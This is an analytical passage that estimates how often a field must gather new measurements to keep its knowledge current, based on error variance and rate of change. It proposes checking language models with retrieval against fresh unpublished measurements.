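How many observations a field needs depends on how fast its facts change. Suppose people want to know a quantity with a typical error of no more than 5, which is a variance of 25, and each measurement is typically off by 10. If the true value typically changes by 2 a year, every year adds 4 to the variance. New measurements must first bring it down from 25 to 21. Since precision is one divided by variance, they have to add

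1/21 − 1/25 = 0.0076.

One measurement adds 1/100, so three measurements every four years are enough. If the true value typically changes by 4 a year, people need seven measurements every year. If it changes by 5 or more, they have to measure more than once a year, however many measurements they take each time. A field such as geology may therefore need few new observations, while one that tracks prices or new software needs a constant supply.

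These figures assume independent errors, so researchers applying them would have to count observations, not publications. They could take a random sample of a field's new documents each year, trace every claim to the measurement or experience behind it, and count each of those once. If the number of documents grew while the number of observations behind them fell, that would be an early warning.

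A direct test would compare models' answers with unpublished measurements. Every year, researchers would measure a random selection of quantities in the field, including some that had changed since the previous year, and ask current models for the same values, with and without retrieval. If the models with retrieval stayed within the error that people in the field can tolerate, even on the quantities that had changed, the supply of new observations would be sufficient for that purpose. If they failed only on those quantities, the researchers would search for published observations of the change. Finding some would mean that the models had missed the evidence or given it too little weight, while finding none would mean that people had stopped reporting what they saw or that nobody had looked.
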